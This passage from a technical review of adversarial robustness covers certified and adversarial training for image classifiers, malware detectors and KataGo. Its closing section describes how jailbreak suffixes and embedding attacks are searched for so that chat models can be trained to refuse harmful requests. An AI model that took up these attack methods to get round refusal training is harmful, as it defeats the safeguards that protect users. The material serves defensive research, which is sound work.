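|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained (De Palma) | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2%* |
| 2/255 | Interval training, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 69.2% | – | 56.0% |
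| 2/255 | SABR, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 82.0% | – | 64.1% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | 2024 record (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% | None listed |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained (De Palma) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0%* |
| 8/255 | Interval training, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 51.0% | – | 35.4% |
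| 8/255 | CC-Dist (De Palma) | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |

*First 500 test images only.

At 8/255, training for certificates lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on unaltered images and about five points under attack, compared with adversarial training of a similar network. This loss comes mainly from training the network to be provable, and better verifiers would recover little of it. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than one point below its accuracy under AutoAttack, so almost every image it classifies correctly under attack already has a proof.

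On easier data, the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs is small. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, AD-CERT reached 98.9% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 99.4% for its teacher, and 94.0% certified accuracy.

At 8/255, careful tuning brings the interval method of 2018 within half a point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that improvement at larger budgets has stalled. SortNet does better at 8/255 with a different design, in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most twice the budget, so a gap above 16/255 is enough for a certificate. At 2/255, however, SortNet certified only 56.9%.

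Small differences in the table mean little. On Tiny-ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certified 30.7% of images and AD-CERT 28.2%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, although Melis and colleagues call AD-CERT the best method for ReLU networks. Researchers in this field also commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on separate images and got worse results. The usual figures therefore exaggerate how well these methods work on new data.

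### Verifying an adversarially trained network afterwards

The simplest approach, training a network adversarially and verifying it afterward, mostly fails even for seven-layer networks. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image and certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Melis and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image and could not verify any of the first ten images in any dataset they tested, including MNIST.

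Tiny-ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255, was a partial exception, as De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 images. Melis and colleagues failed on ten images, but this doesn't contradict De Palma's result, because ten failures in a row would happen about 15% of the time at that success rate.

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report certifying 94% for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but only for changes they describe as small. When the perturbation budget is small enough, almost no unit can cross the bend in its activation function, so verification becomes easy. Their result therefore doesn't show that such networks can be verified at the standard budgets.

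The networks may still be safe despite these failures. At 8/255, De Palma's adversarially trained network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost zero to that figure. The leading CIFAR-10 networks are much larger, which makes exact verification even harder. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at about 100,000 activations (the outputs of a network's units), and only for networks whose training restricted what they could learn.

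### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks because it doesn't analyse their internal calculations. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and covers changes to the image up to a certain straight-line distance.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network assigns class A to at least a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $d$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. The proof identifies which network, among all those consistent with $p$, would lose the most votes for class A.

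The worst network gives class B to the points that the move makes most likely relative to before, which are the points farthest along the attacker's direction. Its boundary is therefore a flat surface at right angles to that direction. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image to leave a share $p$ of the cloud on class A's side. Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. After the move, the share for class A is

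$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $d<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius. For noise of 0.5 and a probability of at least 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can lower the share for class A to 75% at worst. With more than two classes, the radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

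where $p_A$ is a lower bound for the top class and $p_B$ an upper bound for every other class. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius is possible if these probabilities are all that is known about the network.

A radius of 0.64 doesn't cover the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, which allows a straight-line distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Nobody can compute exactly how often a large network picks each class under random noise, so the certificate holds only "with high probability". Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit for its probability. If that limit is correct, no attack within the certified radius can change the smoothed prediction. If it is too high, the certificate may be false. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius because of the random noise sampled,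 which is different from 0.1% of attacks succeeding. At that rate, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

The guarantee applies to an ideal classifier that takes all possible noise into account. A program in use estimates the winning class from a limited number of noisy copies of the image, and it abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can make the program abstain by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where two classes are nearly tied.

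On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3.0, which required more noise, they certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. They trained the network on noisy images, rather than on simulated attacks, so that it could handle the noise. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

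*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports computing certificates almost ten times faster by using a linear approximation of the network around each image. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for critical security uses. Like SortNet, it builds in a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as the input changes, and it scales this approach to networks with billions of parameters. Its certificates involve no random sampling.

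### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only its own perturbation set. For example, a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value doesn't cover shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which can change many values by far more. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

Each new image needs its own certificate. A user can run the verifier on it, but the true label is unknown, so the check can show only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the check succeeds and the image is an attacked version of an original within the budget, the network would have given the original the same label, because the original lies in the region that the verifier checked. An exact check that takes several minutes is too slow for most live systems, but an interval bound is quick to compute.

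The verifier may contain errors, and its proof may assume slightly different arithmetic from the computer's. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that some verification tools are sound only for exact real numbers, while computers use rounded floating-point numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. If a proof shows only that the correct class always scores at least 0.00000001 higher than any other, rounding could produce a tie or put another class ahead. A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every bound in the pessimistic direction, but the proof must also cover rounding in the deployed network.

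Urban and Miné explain that, under aviation standards, a proof about a program's source code doesn't count for the compiled program unless the compilation process is also certified.

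## Malware detectors trained on simulated attacks

Any small change to the pixels of a photograph gives another photograph, so a limit on the change to each pixel is a workable way to describe what an attacker can do. Altered malware must still run and do harm, and no simple formula describes the changes that meet this condition. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) warns that adapting attack methods from images to malware is not trivial.

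### Feature vectors and working programs

Many detectors first turn a program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that records, for example, which system functions the program calls. Often each number can only be 0 or 1. A feature-space attack changes the vector directly, while a realisable attack changes the program itself without breaking it, then computes the new vector.

A feature-space attack is much easier to simulate, but it may produce a vector that no program has. Suppose a detector of botnet traffic (messages between hijacked computers) records 10 connections, 500 bytes per connection and 5,000 bytes in total. The attack might lower the total to 4,000 and leave the other two numbers alone, which is impossible because 10 connections of 500 bytes add up to 5,000.

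Distance is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can add many instructions that do nothing, which changes the vector a lot without changing the program's behaviour. Removing a single element, however, can disable the malware.

Realisable attacks take far more computing time than attacks on features alone. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.002 seconds per example for a gradient attack on Windows malware features and 45 seconds for an attack that rewrites the program and checks that it still works. At 45 seconds each, the 11 million attacks that Kantchelian and colleagues used to harden their trees would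 take one machine about 16 years.

In principle, training on feature-space attacks could still be enough to protect a detector against real ones. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) argues that if the perturbation set contains the vector of every program the attacker could write, a detector that resists the worst vector in the set also resists every real attack. Vectors in the set that no real program could have only make training harder and may lower ordinary accuracy. But the argument holds only if the set is large enough and the simulated attacker finds the worst vector in it.

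### Four detectors of malicious PDF files

Tong and colleagues tested four detectors, all support vector machines, on a public archive of PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost examine how the parts of a file are connected. The two versions of PDFRate examine a file's content and metadata. One uses the actual values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

They hardened the detectors with the retraining algorithm, described earlier, that keeps every old attack. One version simulated attacks by changing feature vectors, and another used EvadeML, a program that alters real PDF files and checks that they still behave maliciously. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files each detector still caught when EvadeML tried to disguise them.

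| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on feature-space attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, actual values | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (no retraining needed) |

Feature-space training worked fully for the content-based detector that needed it, but only partly for the two structural detectors. Surprisingly, discarding detail from the features was enough to give complete protection against EvadeML (last row).

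For the fourth column, Tong and colleagues made a small correction to the simulated attacker. They looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious behaviour. They found eight among the 6,087 features of SL2013 and barred the simulated attacker from changing them. Ordinary statistics would not have identified all eight. When the researchers used a standard method to select eight useful features, only three were conserved, because many of the best signs of malware are habits that an attacker can easily drop.

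False alarms rose in the feature-space versions. The retrained detectors still ranked malicious files above harmless ones about 99% of the time, but Hidost caught noticeably less malware at false-alarm rates below 1%. Rates that low matter in practice because a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1%. Holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of the loss, and retraining on EvadeML caused almost no loss.

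The results in the last column look less impressive against other attacks. Tong and colleagues tried five more. Most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML caught none of the attacks from one of these, MalGAN, while the versions trained in feature space with conserved features caught them all. MalGAN produced feature vectors rather than actual files, but it only adds features, which an attacker could do in a real PDF. Another attack exploited a bug in the code that extracts PDFRate's features. The EvadeML-hardened version of PDFRate that uses real-valued features caught only about 30% of these attacks, while the feature-space version still caught 100%.

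A real attack program tries only the changes its designers thought of, and a detector trained on its attacks can learn patterns specific to that program. A feature-space search is less tied to one method. Neither kind of training helps when the attacker uses parts of a file that the features don't record, as one of the five attacks did against SL2013 and Hidost.

### Windows programs and botnet traffic

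Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether fast, unrealistic attacks could replace slow, realistic ones in training, and found that they could not for Windows malware. Before this training, their random forest detector caught 76.3% of malware altered by AIMED, the realistic attack. They then altered 1,500 malicious examples with each of several attacks and retrained the detector on the results. Training on gradient attacks raised the detection rate against AIMED to 76.8%. Training on a slower feature-space search that followed some known rules about program files gave 75.8%, slightly below the original rate. Training on AIMED raised the rate to 95.2%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.2%.

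Using 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 changed nothing, seemingly because the simulated attacks moved examples to the wrong part of the feature space. AIMED moved examples about 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program, while the unrealistic attacks moved them about 0.02 times that distance. The directions also differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39. The perturbations used in training therefore left out most of what the real attack did, so the argument that impossible vectors do no harm did not apply. A feature-space attack that made much larger changes might have done better. The 95.2% result also benefited from testing with the same attack used in training.

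For detecting botnet traffic, training on the fast gradient attack worked as well as training on the realistic one. On three datasets, neural networks caught 0%, 85% and 71% of disguised botnet traffic before adversarial training and 100% after training on either attack. The two attacks moved examples in nearly the same direction, and both relied mainly on the same feature, a count of bytes sent. The gradient attack took an eighth of the time, and training on it reduced ordinary performance less.

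These perfect scores count only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also get 100%. On one dataset the network was poor to begin with, ranking botnet traffic above normal traffic only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Research on commercial systems has met the same difficulty with simulation. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a model that a well-known antivirus company uses to classify reports of what a program did when it ran. They consider adversarial training the only defence that gives robustness in practice, but found that it had to be modified to work on such reports. They used reinforcement learning, in which an attacker learns by trial and error, and changed the programs rather than the reports.

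*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) repeatedly attacks and retrains detectors on three malware families. Its realistic attack at first disguised 93%, 98% and 73% of the samples. The paper describes its procedure as effective against adaptive attacks, but for each family the comparison uses feature vectors from only 250 malicious and 250 harmless files. Even a detector with no false alarms on 250 files could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, which is too high for a product that scans millions of files.

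### What decides the outcome on Android

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, varied many of these factors together. They trained linear support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks on two collections of Android apps, using either a large feature set in which most entries are zero (DREBIN) or a small, dense one (RAMDA). They tested the detectors against two realistic attacks. The attacker knows everything about the detector in PK-Greedy and nothing about it in EvadeDroid.

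To compare detectors that start at different levels, they measured the share of each detector's initial weakness that training removed. If a detector catches 40% of disguised apps before training and 70% after, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a relative gain of 50%. Without this correction, a detector that was robust from the start, like the second version of PDFRate, would make any training method look good.

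Neural networks using the large feature set showed the same narrow protection that Tong and colleagues had found. Training on PK-Greedy raised detection of PK-Greedy by 63.6 points but of EvadeDroid by only 0.3. Training on JSMA, an unrealistic feature-space attack, raised detection of PK-Greedy by 59.3 points and of EvadeDroid by 48.4. On the small feature set, however, networks trained on EvadeDroid resisted both PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid well. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a search is more likely to reach all the weak regions when there are fewer features.

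Training on realistic examples reduced ordinary performance less than training on gradient attacks, which can produce feature vectors no real app could have. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For the linear classifier on the large feature set, F1 fell from 86.1% to 72.6% after training on gradient attacks, but only to 85.1% after training on realistic examples from PK-Greedy. Impossible vectors can lie among those of harmless apps, and a linear classifier's straight boundary can't bend around them. The neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, kept an F1 of 89% or above in both cases.

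Training on a stronger attack did not reliably make detectors more robust. Of 240 detectors trained on JSMA, which tends to find less damaging changes, 120 were more robust against the realistic attacks than their counterparts trained on the stronger gradient attack.

Bostani and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that extra examples are useless, which they attribute to both Dyrmishi and colleagues and Lucas, Pai and colleagues. The latter's paper, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied detectors that read the bytes of a program file directly. In the Android tests, neural networks often became more robust as the share of attacked malware in training rose. This counts against the general rule that Dyrmishi and colleagues drew from their Windows result, that an unrealistic attack which fails at small scale will always fail. It doesn't contradict the Windows result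 itself, since 6,000 examples in the wrong region are no better than 1,500.

### A convergence proof for malware

Before PAD, adversarial training for malware was heuristic in the sense of the 2018 judgement. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) adapted the min-max problem to features that are 0 or 1. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that most defences borrowed from image classification worked poorly, with adversarial training the exception. Li and colleagues retested a version of the 2018 method on Malscan, a collection of about 23,000 Android apps. The detector caught 99% of malware under one multi-step attack but only 6% under another, which differed mainly in how it measured the length of a step.

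PAD adds a second network that gives each app a suspicion score, which is high when the app looks unlike the training data. To get through, an attacker must fool the malware detector and also keep this score low. If only the second network objects, the system answers "not sure" and passes the app on for further analysis. The simulated attacker therefore maximises

$$J(x)=L(x)-\lambda\,\psi(x),$$

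where $L$ is the malware detector's loss, $\psi$ is the suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score.

The design makes $\psi$ curve upwards everywhere, so subtracting enough of it from the loss $L$ should turn $J$ into a single dome. Suppose the upward curvature of $L$ is at most 2 and that of $\psi$ is at least 3. With $\lambda=1$, $J$ curves downwards by at least 1 and has only one peak. With $\lambda=0.5$, the curvature subtracted may be only 1.5, which is less than 2, so $J$ may have several peaks. PAD is designed to produce the dome that Wang and colleagues had to assume. It still requires the loss to be smooth, which rules out ReLU units, and $\lambda$ to be large enough.

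Under these assumptions, the share of the possible increase in $J$ that the attack misses after $T$ steps is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot\frac{\lambda M-L_f}{\lambda L_g+L_f}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ and $L_g$ are the least and greatest curvature of $\psi$, and $L_f$ is the greatest curvature of the loss. The second fraction can't exceed 1. The experiments used 10,000 features, and comparable training attacks took 50 steps. With these values, even in the best case, the formula gives $\exp(-0.005)$, or 99.5%, so it guarantees only half a percent of the possible increase. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 23,000 steps. The attack may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

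The second theorem is about training and, like the one by Wang and colleagues, leaves an error that depends on how good the attack is. Li and colleagues call the result provable robustness, but neither theorem limits how many malicious apps can evade the detector.

They also checked the dome assumption on 100 apps from each of two collections. Most of the measured curvatures were close to zero, which weakens the guarantee further. On Malscan some were positive, so the assumption failed there. They note that the detector was robust anyway, but the proof doesn't explain why.

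The table compares PAD with an ordinary network and with AT-MaxMA, an earlier form of adversarial training that has no proof. The attacker knows about both of PAD's networks. The mimicry attack makes a malicious app resemble each of 30 harmless ones in turn and keeps the version that works best.

| Collection | Detector | False alarms | Malware stopped, repeated gradient attacks | Malware stopped, mimicry |
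|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Ordinary | 0.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Drebin | AT-MaxMA | 3.1% | 70% | 71% |
| Drebin | PAD | 2.4% | 89% | 74% |
| Malscan | Ordinary | 2.7% | 0% | 7% |
| Malscan | AT-MaxMA | 8.8% | 47% | 52% |
| Malscan | PAD | 8.6% | 83% | 54% |

PAD is clearly better against gradient attacks, but its lead is only one to four points against mimicry, which uses no gradients. On Malscan it stopped 97% of malware under the attack used in its training and 54% under mimicry. Either the gradient search misses much more effective changes, or $J$ is a poor measure of what gets an app past both networks. When Li and colleagues gave attacked examples more weight in training, PAD stopped 85% of the mimicry attacks on Drebin, but its F1 score without attacks fell from 90% to 78%.

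The false-alarm figures exclude apps rejected as suspicious. In the attack tests, the threshold for suspicion rejected 5% of ordinary held-out apps, some of which would need further analysis. Even without these, if one app in 1,000 is malicious, the false-alarm rate on Drebin means about 24 false alarms for each malicious app, compared with between four and five for the ordinary network.

Outside assessments of PAD are limited. Bostani and colleagues list it among studies that vary one factor at a time and test against weak or unrealistic attacks. They also dispute its premise that training needs the most damaging examples. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) places it among defences of varying effectiveness and limits its own tests to feature-space attacks. Li and colleagues ran their attacks on real apps, and PAD performed about as well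 as Microsoft's scanner but worse than Avira's and ESET's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAD because the attackers knew its features but not the scanners'.

### Retraining on attacks collected in the field

A company could also wait for evasive malware to appear, label it and retrain on it. Such examples are realisable by definition, so the detector doesn't lose accuracy by learning to resist feature vectors that no working malware could produce. The studies above all generated their attacks in the laboratory, but some of their results are relevant to how well this approach would work.

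Retraining a detector only on real attacks would be slow. SL2013 needed ten rounds of retraining against EvadeML, and the attack began to fail only after the sixth. Each round can start immediately in a laboratory, but in the field it has to wait for attackers to respond and for someone to catch them. If that took a month, ten rounds would take ten months, even against attackers who never changed their method. A collection of real attacks also covers only what attackers have already tried, and detectors trained on a single real attack did badly against others.

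Reliable labels are hard to get. In the Malscan dataset, an app counts as malicious if at least five commercial scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. Malware that evades every scanner is therefore labeled harmless in the training data, much as missed spam was in the repeated game of 2004. Running each suspicious program in isolation gives better evidence, but in the Windows experiments this took one to two minutes per file, or 70 to 140 days of machine time for 100,000 files.

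Malware also changes over time as its authors write new programs, whether or not they are trying to evade a particular detector. Li and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this drift, because they split their apps into training and test sets at random. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured it for Android detectors trained on an attacker that learns a general strategy instead of solving each example separately. These hardened detectors were less accurate at first, but as the test apps became newer, four of the seven did better than their ordinary versions on a measure of F1 over time. The average gain was 2.8, compared with 1.1 for training on an attack that optimises each example separately. The hardened detectors also resisted an attack they had not seen in training. The gain over time is mild, so it is still necessary to keep collecting new malware.

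Dyrmishi and colleagues propose using a small set of captured attacks to guide a fast simulation, so that it changes the same features by similar amounts. This might help because the fast attacks in their Windows experiment failed by searching too close to the original programs.

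## Repeated retraining in Go programs and language models

The board game Go is a favorable setting for testing whether repeated retraining can use up an attacker's options. Unlike malware, which attackers can alter in ways nobody can list, Go has a short list of legal moves at every turn and a clear winner, and the best Go programs play far better than any human. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of attack and retraining, then trained new attackers against the resulting program.

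### The attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It also searches possible continuations before each move, and the number it examines is roughly the number of "visits", the standard measure of how much it searches.

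In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later study, trained an attacker to beat KataGo. The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights or gradients. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, although amateurs can easily beat the attacker.

The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then wins by slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. A person would make the ring safe by capturing the stones inside it.

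### Nine rounds

In each round, Tseng and colleagues first trained the Go program against a frozen copy of the latest attacker. These games made up 18% of the total, and in the rest the program played itself to preserve its general strength. When the program's win rate levelled off, they trained the attacker against the new version. The attacker usually began against a program using little search, and they doubled the search each time the attacker was winning about three-quarters of its games.

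The last column of the table shows how far each attacker got. A GPU-day is one day's work by one V100 graphics processor.

| Round | Training the program (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) | Most search the attacker trained against (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
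| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The program quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even against such weak players. In the ninth round, its win rate stayed near 97% at 300 visits and rose from 49% to 74% at 8 visits.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. From the sixth round, Tseng and colleagues limited most attackers to a fixed amount of training, so the low figures in the last column don't show that the program had become hard to beat.

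The program never trained against the ninth attacker, which won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Developing this attacker, including the original 2023 attack, took 26% as much computation as the final program. The retrained program also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games to the KataGo version it started from, though it was still far stronger than any human.

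### The last attacker and the earlier programs

The ninth attacker also beat every earlier version of the program, even when those versions used a lot of search. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the programs they had trained on, but this doesn't show that those programs were robust, since the ninth attacker beat them too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers probably got stuck refining a poor strategy, though they can't rule out that good attacks on those versions took longer to find.

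The result also differs from the cycling that theorists have proved for some retraining procedures. In the one-feature example, each attack worked only against the latest classifier and failed against the one before it. In Go, newer attackers beat older programs, and newer programs beat older attackers. The newer programs could still beat older attackers because their training data included the games from all earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but it resembles Li and colleagues' retraining algorithm, which keeps every old attack.

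The guarantee that Li and colleagues proved applies only once the attacker finds nothing new. The Go experiment ended before that point because the computing budget ran out.

### New attacks on the final program

The ninth attacker had trained against the program in every round. Tseng and colleagues also tested the final program against two more attackers, which they trained without access to the intermediate versions.

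| Attacker | Computation, as a share of the final program's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari", from an early version of the 2023 attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| "Stall", from the finished 2023 attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% |

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of the first attacker's games. A large ring had formed by move 102, and the attacker spent more than 100 moves enclosing it, while leaving many of its own stones where the program could have captured them immediately. The program made the losing mistake on move 222.

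Retraining did make the program harder to beat when it uses a lot of search. The 2023 attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and still won 72% at ten million. But the low win rates of the two new attackers don't prove that the final program is safe with that much search, since the ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. An attacker's progress in training is also hard to predict. The 2023 attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked.

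All the successful attacks on the final program used a ring of stones. The attackers varied its size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can defend against one version can probably defend against them all, but the program had to learn each variation separately.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might miss the overall shape of a ring. They trained a strong program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an attacker adapted to it. They now suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

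### KataGo's own retraining

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun adding the ring attack to the program's regular training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions. Outsiders have measured the results of this retraining several times, which is rare for a publicly used program.

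The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers kept succeeding. One won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and another won 65% against the December 2023 version. A third attacker used a weakness unrelated to rings. It led the December version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped the program from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply with more search.

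In February 2024 Wu added positions from the last two attackers to KataGo's training data. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the May version, using 293 GPU-days of extra training, or 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adapted attacker won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

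The fall from 65% to 3% was a real improvement, but only against one known attacker. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring instead how much computation it takes to train an attacker that wins, say, half its games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this figure, since an attack that needs less computation may exist. An attacker needed at most 9% of the computation used to train KataGo to beat the May version more than half the time, including all the computation used for the earlier attackers it was built from.

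Tseng and colleagues still see some hope for the method. Learning to resist a known attack takes little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the remaining weaknesses. The obstacle is the time needed to find those attacks. They suggest, among other approaches, attacking the network's internal signals directly, which researchers have also tried with language models.

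### How the loop changes for language models

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker tries to word or alter a request so that the model answers it. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for such requests and train the model to refuse them.

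Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient from one to the next. An attacker who may add 20 tokens to a request, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about $10^{90}$ possible additions, and a real attacker can also rewrite the whole request. Nobody has defined a perturbation set that contains every way a person might write a request without changing its purpose, so there is no definite set of inputs for a certificate to cover.

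Success is also harder to define for language models. An image has a correct label and a Go game has a winner, but someone has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the grader. If the grader wrongly passes a harmful answer, the model under test looks safer than it is. A model can also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so tests need to include harmless requests.

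### Training on text attacks

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 in 2024. During training, this method searches for a string of tokens that, when added after a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin a particular harmful answer. The search improves the string in steps, testing about 500 candidates at each step. Training then makes the model more likely to refuse and less likely to give the harmful answer. It also includes ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

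The search takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model for each attack update, which uses five search steps. A single training update took 26 minutes on one processor.

### Training on attacks inside the model

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over text by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it first converts tokens into. Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (1.00, 0.20) and the attacker can move it a straight-line distance of up to 0.05. The attacker could change it to (1.03, 0.24), even though no token has that embedding. For the larger models in the study, the limit on this distance was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding.

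This gives the simulated attacker a perturbation set and a gradient to follow, as with images. The attacker takes ten steps, which require 20 passes through the model, and a training update took 3.2 seconds. Xhonneux and colleagues report that training as a whole needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Part of that reduction came from fewer and smaller updates.

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful answer. Let $u$ be an ordinary request and $v$ a good answer to it. The attacker chooses the allowed change $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most probable. Apart from the weights on the three terms, the method called CAT then minimises

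$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(v\mid u).$$

The three terms of the loss reward refusing under attack, penalise the harmful answer and reward useful replies to ordinary requests. The attacker tries to elicit the harmful answer rather than maximise this loss, so the attacker and the model have different objectives, as in the method Robey and colleagues proposed for images.

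The middle term has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering it long after the model had become safe enough. For example, reducing the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the term by 4.6. In early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when training lowered this term too far. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cutoff beyond which further reductions have almost no effect on the loss.

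Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares how strongly the trained model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer under attack with how strongly the original model preferred it without one. If $h$ is the increase in this preference, measured in log-odds, the loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target is an increase of 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of the refusal by about 7.4. The loss rises again beyond the target, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal.

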